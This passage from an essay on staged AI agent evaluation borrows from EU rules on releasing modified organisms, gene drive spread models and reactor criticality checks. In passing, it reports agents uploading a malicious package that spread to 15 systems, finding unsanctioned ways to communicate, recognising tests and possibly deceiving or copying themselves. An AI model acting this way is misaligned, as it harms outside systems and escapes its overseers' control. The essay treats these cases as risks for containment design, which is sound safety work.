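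Von Kries and Winter (2011), in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, draw out the idea's most useful requirement, which is that developers learn about a risk at a stage before the one where it can do damage. If evaluators want to know whether an agent will deceive strangers, they have to find out while it can't reach any. An applicant also can't excuse a gap by saying that the necessary science doesn't exist yet, because the authority has to refuse if the decision depends on research that nobody has done. By that standard, not knowing how to tell whether a model has recognised the test is a reason to keep it offline.

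Von Kries and Winter also reject the argument that a test can be skipped because earlier steps showed no adverse effects. An applicant may skip a test only if an earlier step, or a valid study elsewhere, tested for that particular risk. If nobody counted the butterflies in a field of maize, the absence of visible harm is no evidence that the maize is safe for them. Similarly, thirty runs without deception are weak evidence if the agent had nobody to deceive. This requirement is stricter than a statistical upper bound, which assumes that the harm could have occurred and that somebody would have seen it.

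The principle is weaker in practice than it sounds. It appears in the directive's preamble, so it isn't a separate condition for a permit under EU law, although it guides how authorities interpret the binding articles. Austria made it binding in its own law. When von Kries and Winter wrote, China required field tests in three stages, the United States recommended a stepwise approach only in guidance, and Brazil had no such principle. Von Kries and Winter examined several EU application files and found that applicants often relied on other studies without meeting the conditions for doing so.

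They identify another gap that evaluators are likely to reproduce. No authority can order a test at one step just to prepare for the next, so a developer may reach the next step without the information it needs. A team can avoid this by writing the questions for step 5 before it starts step 4.

### Gene drives

Stepwise release assumes that a small release does less harm than a large one. That assumption can fail for a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The usual plan is to test them in phases, first in the laboratory, then in large cages, then through a small release in an isolated place such as an island, before wider use.

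A simple model shows why the third phase is so different from the second. Suppose every carrier passes the drive to all its offspring, the drive does the insects no harm, and they mate at random. An ordinary copy of the gene then survives only in the offspring of insects with two ordinary copies to draw on, so the share of ordinary copies is squared in every generation. If the drive starts with a share q of all copies, its share after n generations is:

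1 − (1 − q)^(2ⁿ)

| Generations after release | Share of gene copies if the release starts at 1% | If it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92% | 23% |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 98% |

If a gene drive spreads perfectly, releasing a tenth as many insects delays the result by three or four generations, which for mosquitoes is a few months, but doesn't make the result ten times smaller. Real gene drives spread less perfectly because some insects become resistant and the drive often weakens its carriers. Researchers are also designing drives that die out after several generations.

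Some things an agent can do spread in the same way. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package once, and within about an hour the package was on 15 systems. So a test with one agent and ten minutes of internet access isn't a small dose if the agent can publish something in that time. A model able to copy itself to new machines would be even more like the gene drive. Evaluators can test such abilities in phases inside the sandbox, but they need to have answered the question before they go beyond it, because the first step outside may be the only one. They can also copy the self-limiting designs, for example by building practice targets so that any attack written for them fails on ordinary software.

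### The approach to criticality

Nuclear physicists also handle something that can spread, but they can measure how close they are to losing control of it. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the chain dies out, and one initial split leads to a total of:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

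At k = 0.5 the total is 2, and at k = 0.9 it is 10. At k = 1, which physicists call criticality, the reaction sustains itself, and above k = 1 it grows.

To start a new reactor, physicists add fuel a little at a time with a steady source of neutrons in place, and count the neutrons after each addition. They plot 1 divided by the multiplication, which equals 1 − k and falls towards zero as the reactor approaches criticality. They extend the line to predict how much fuel will make the reactor critical. A common rule limits the next addition to half the predicted remaining amount.

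Evaluators could use this method for groups of agents, where k would be the average number of other agents that each misbehaving agent draws in through messages or shared accounts. In an invented example, evaluators work in a closed simulation and plant one misbehaving agent in each group. Groups of five end up with an average of 1.25 misbehaving agents, and groups of ten with 1.67. Dividing 1 by these numbers gives 0.8 and 0.6. If the result keeps falling by 0.2 for every five agents added, it will reach zero at 25 agents, which is 15 more than in the last group. The next step should add no more than half of those 15, so the next group should have at most 17 agents.

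The rule of adding half bases the size of the next step on a measured distance to the danger. The European directive and the phases for gene drives don't specify its size, only that it should follow from the last step. A team that doubled the size of its groups each time would have gone from 10 agents to 20 and then 40, well past the predicted critical point.

But neutrons follow the same physics throughout the experiment, whereas agents can suddenly change k by finding a new way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did with a software repository. Evaluators also need many repetitions to estimate k, since a single group of ten might produce one misbehaving agent or six. The method also measures only spread, so it misses cases where one agent does all the damage alone, such as by publishing a hospital's records.

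The rule also does not help people who stop following it. In May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was demonstrating to others at Los Alamos how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality by lowering a metal shell over it. He held the shell up with a screwdriver, as he had many times before, instead of using the spacers meant to keep it from closing. With seven other people in the room, the screwdriver slipped and the core went critical. Slotin died nine days later.
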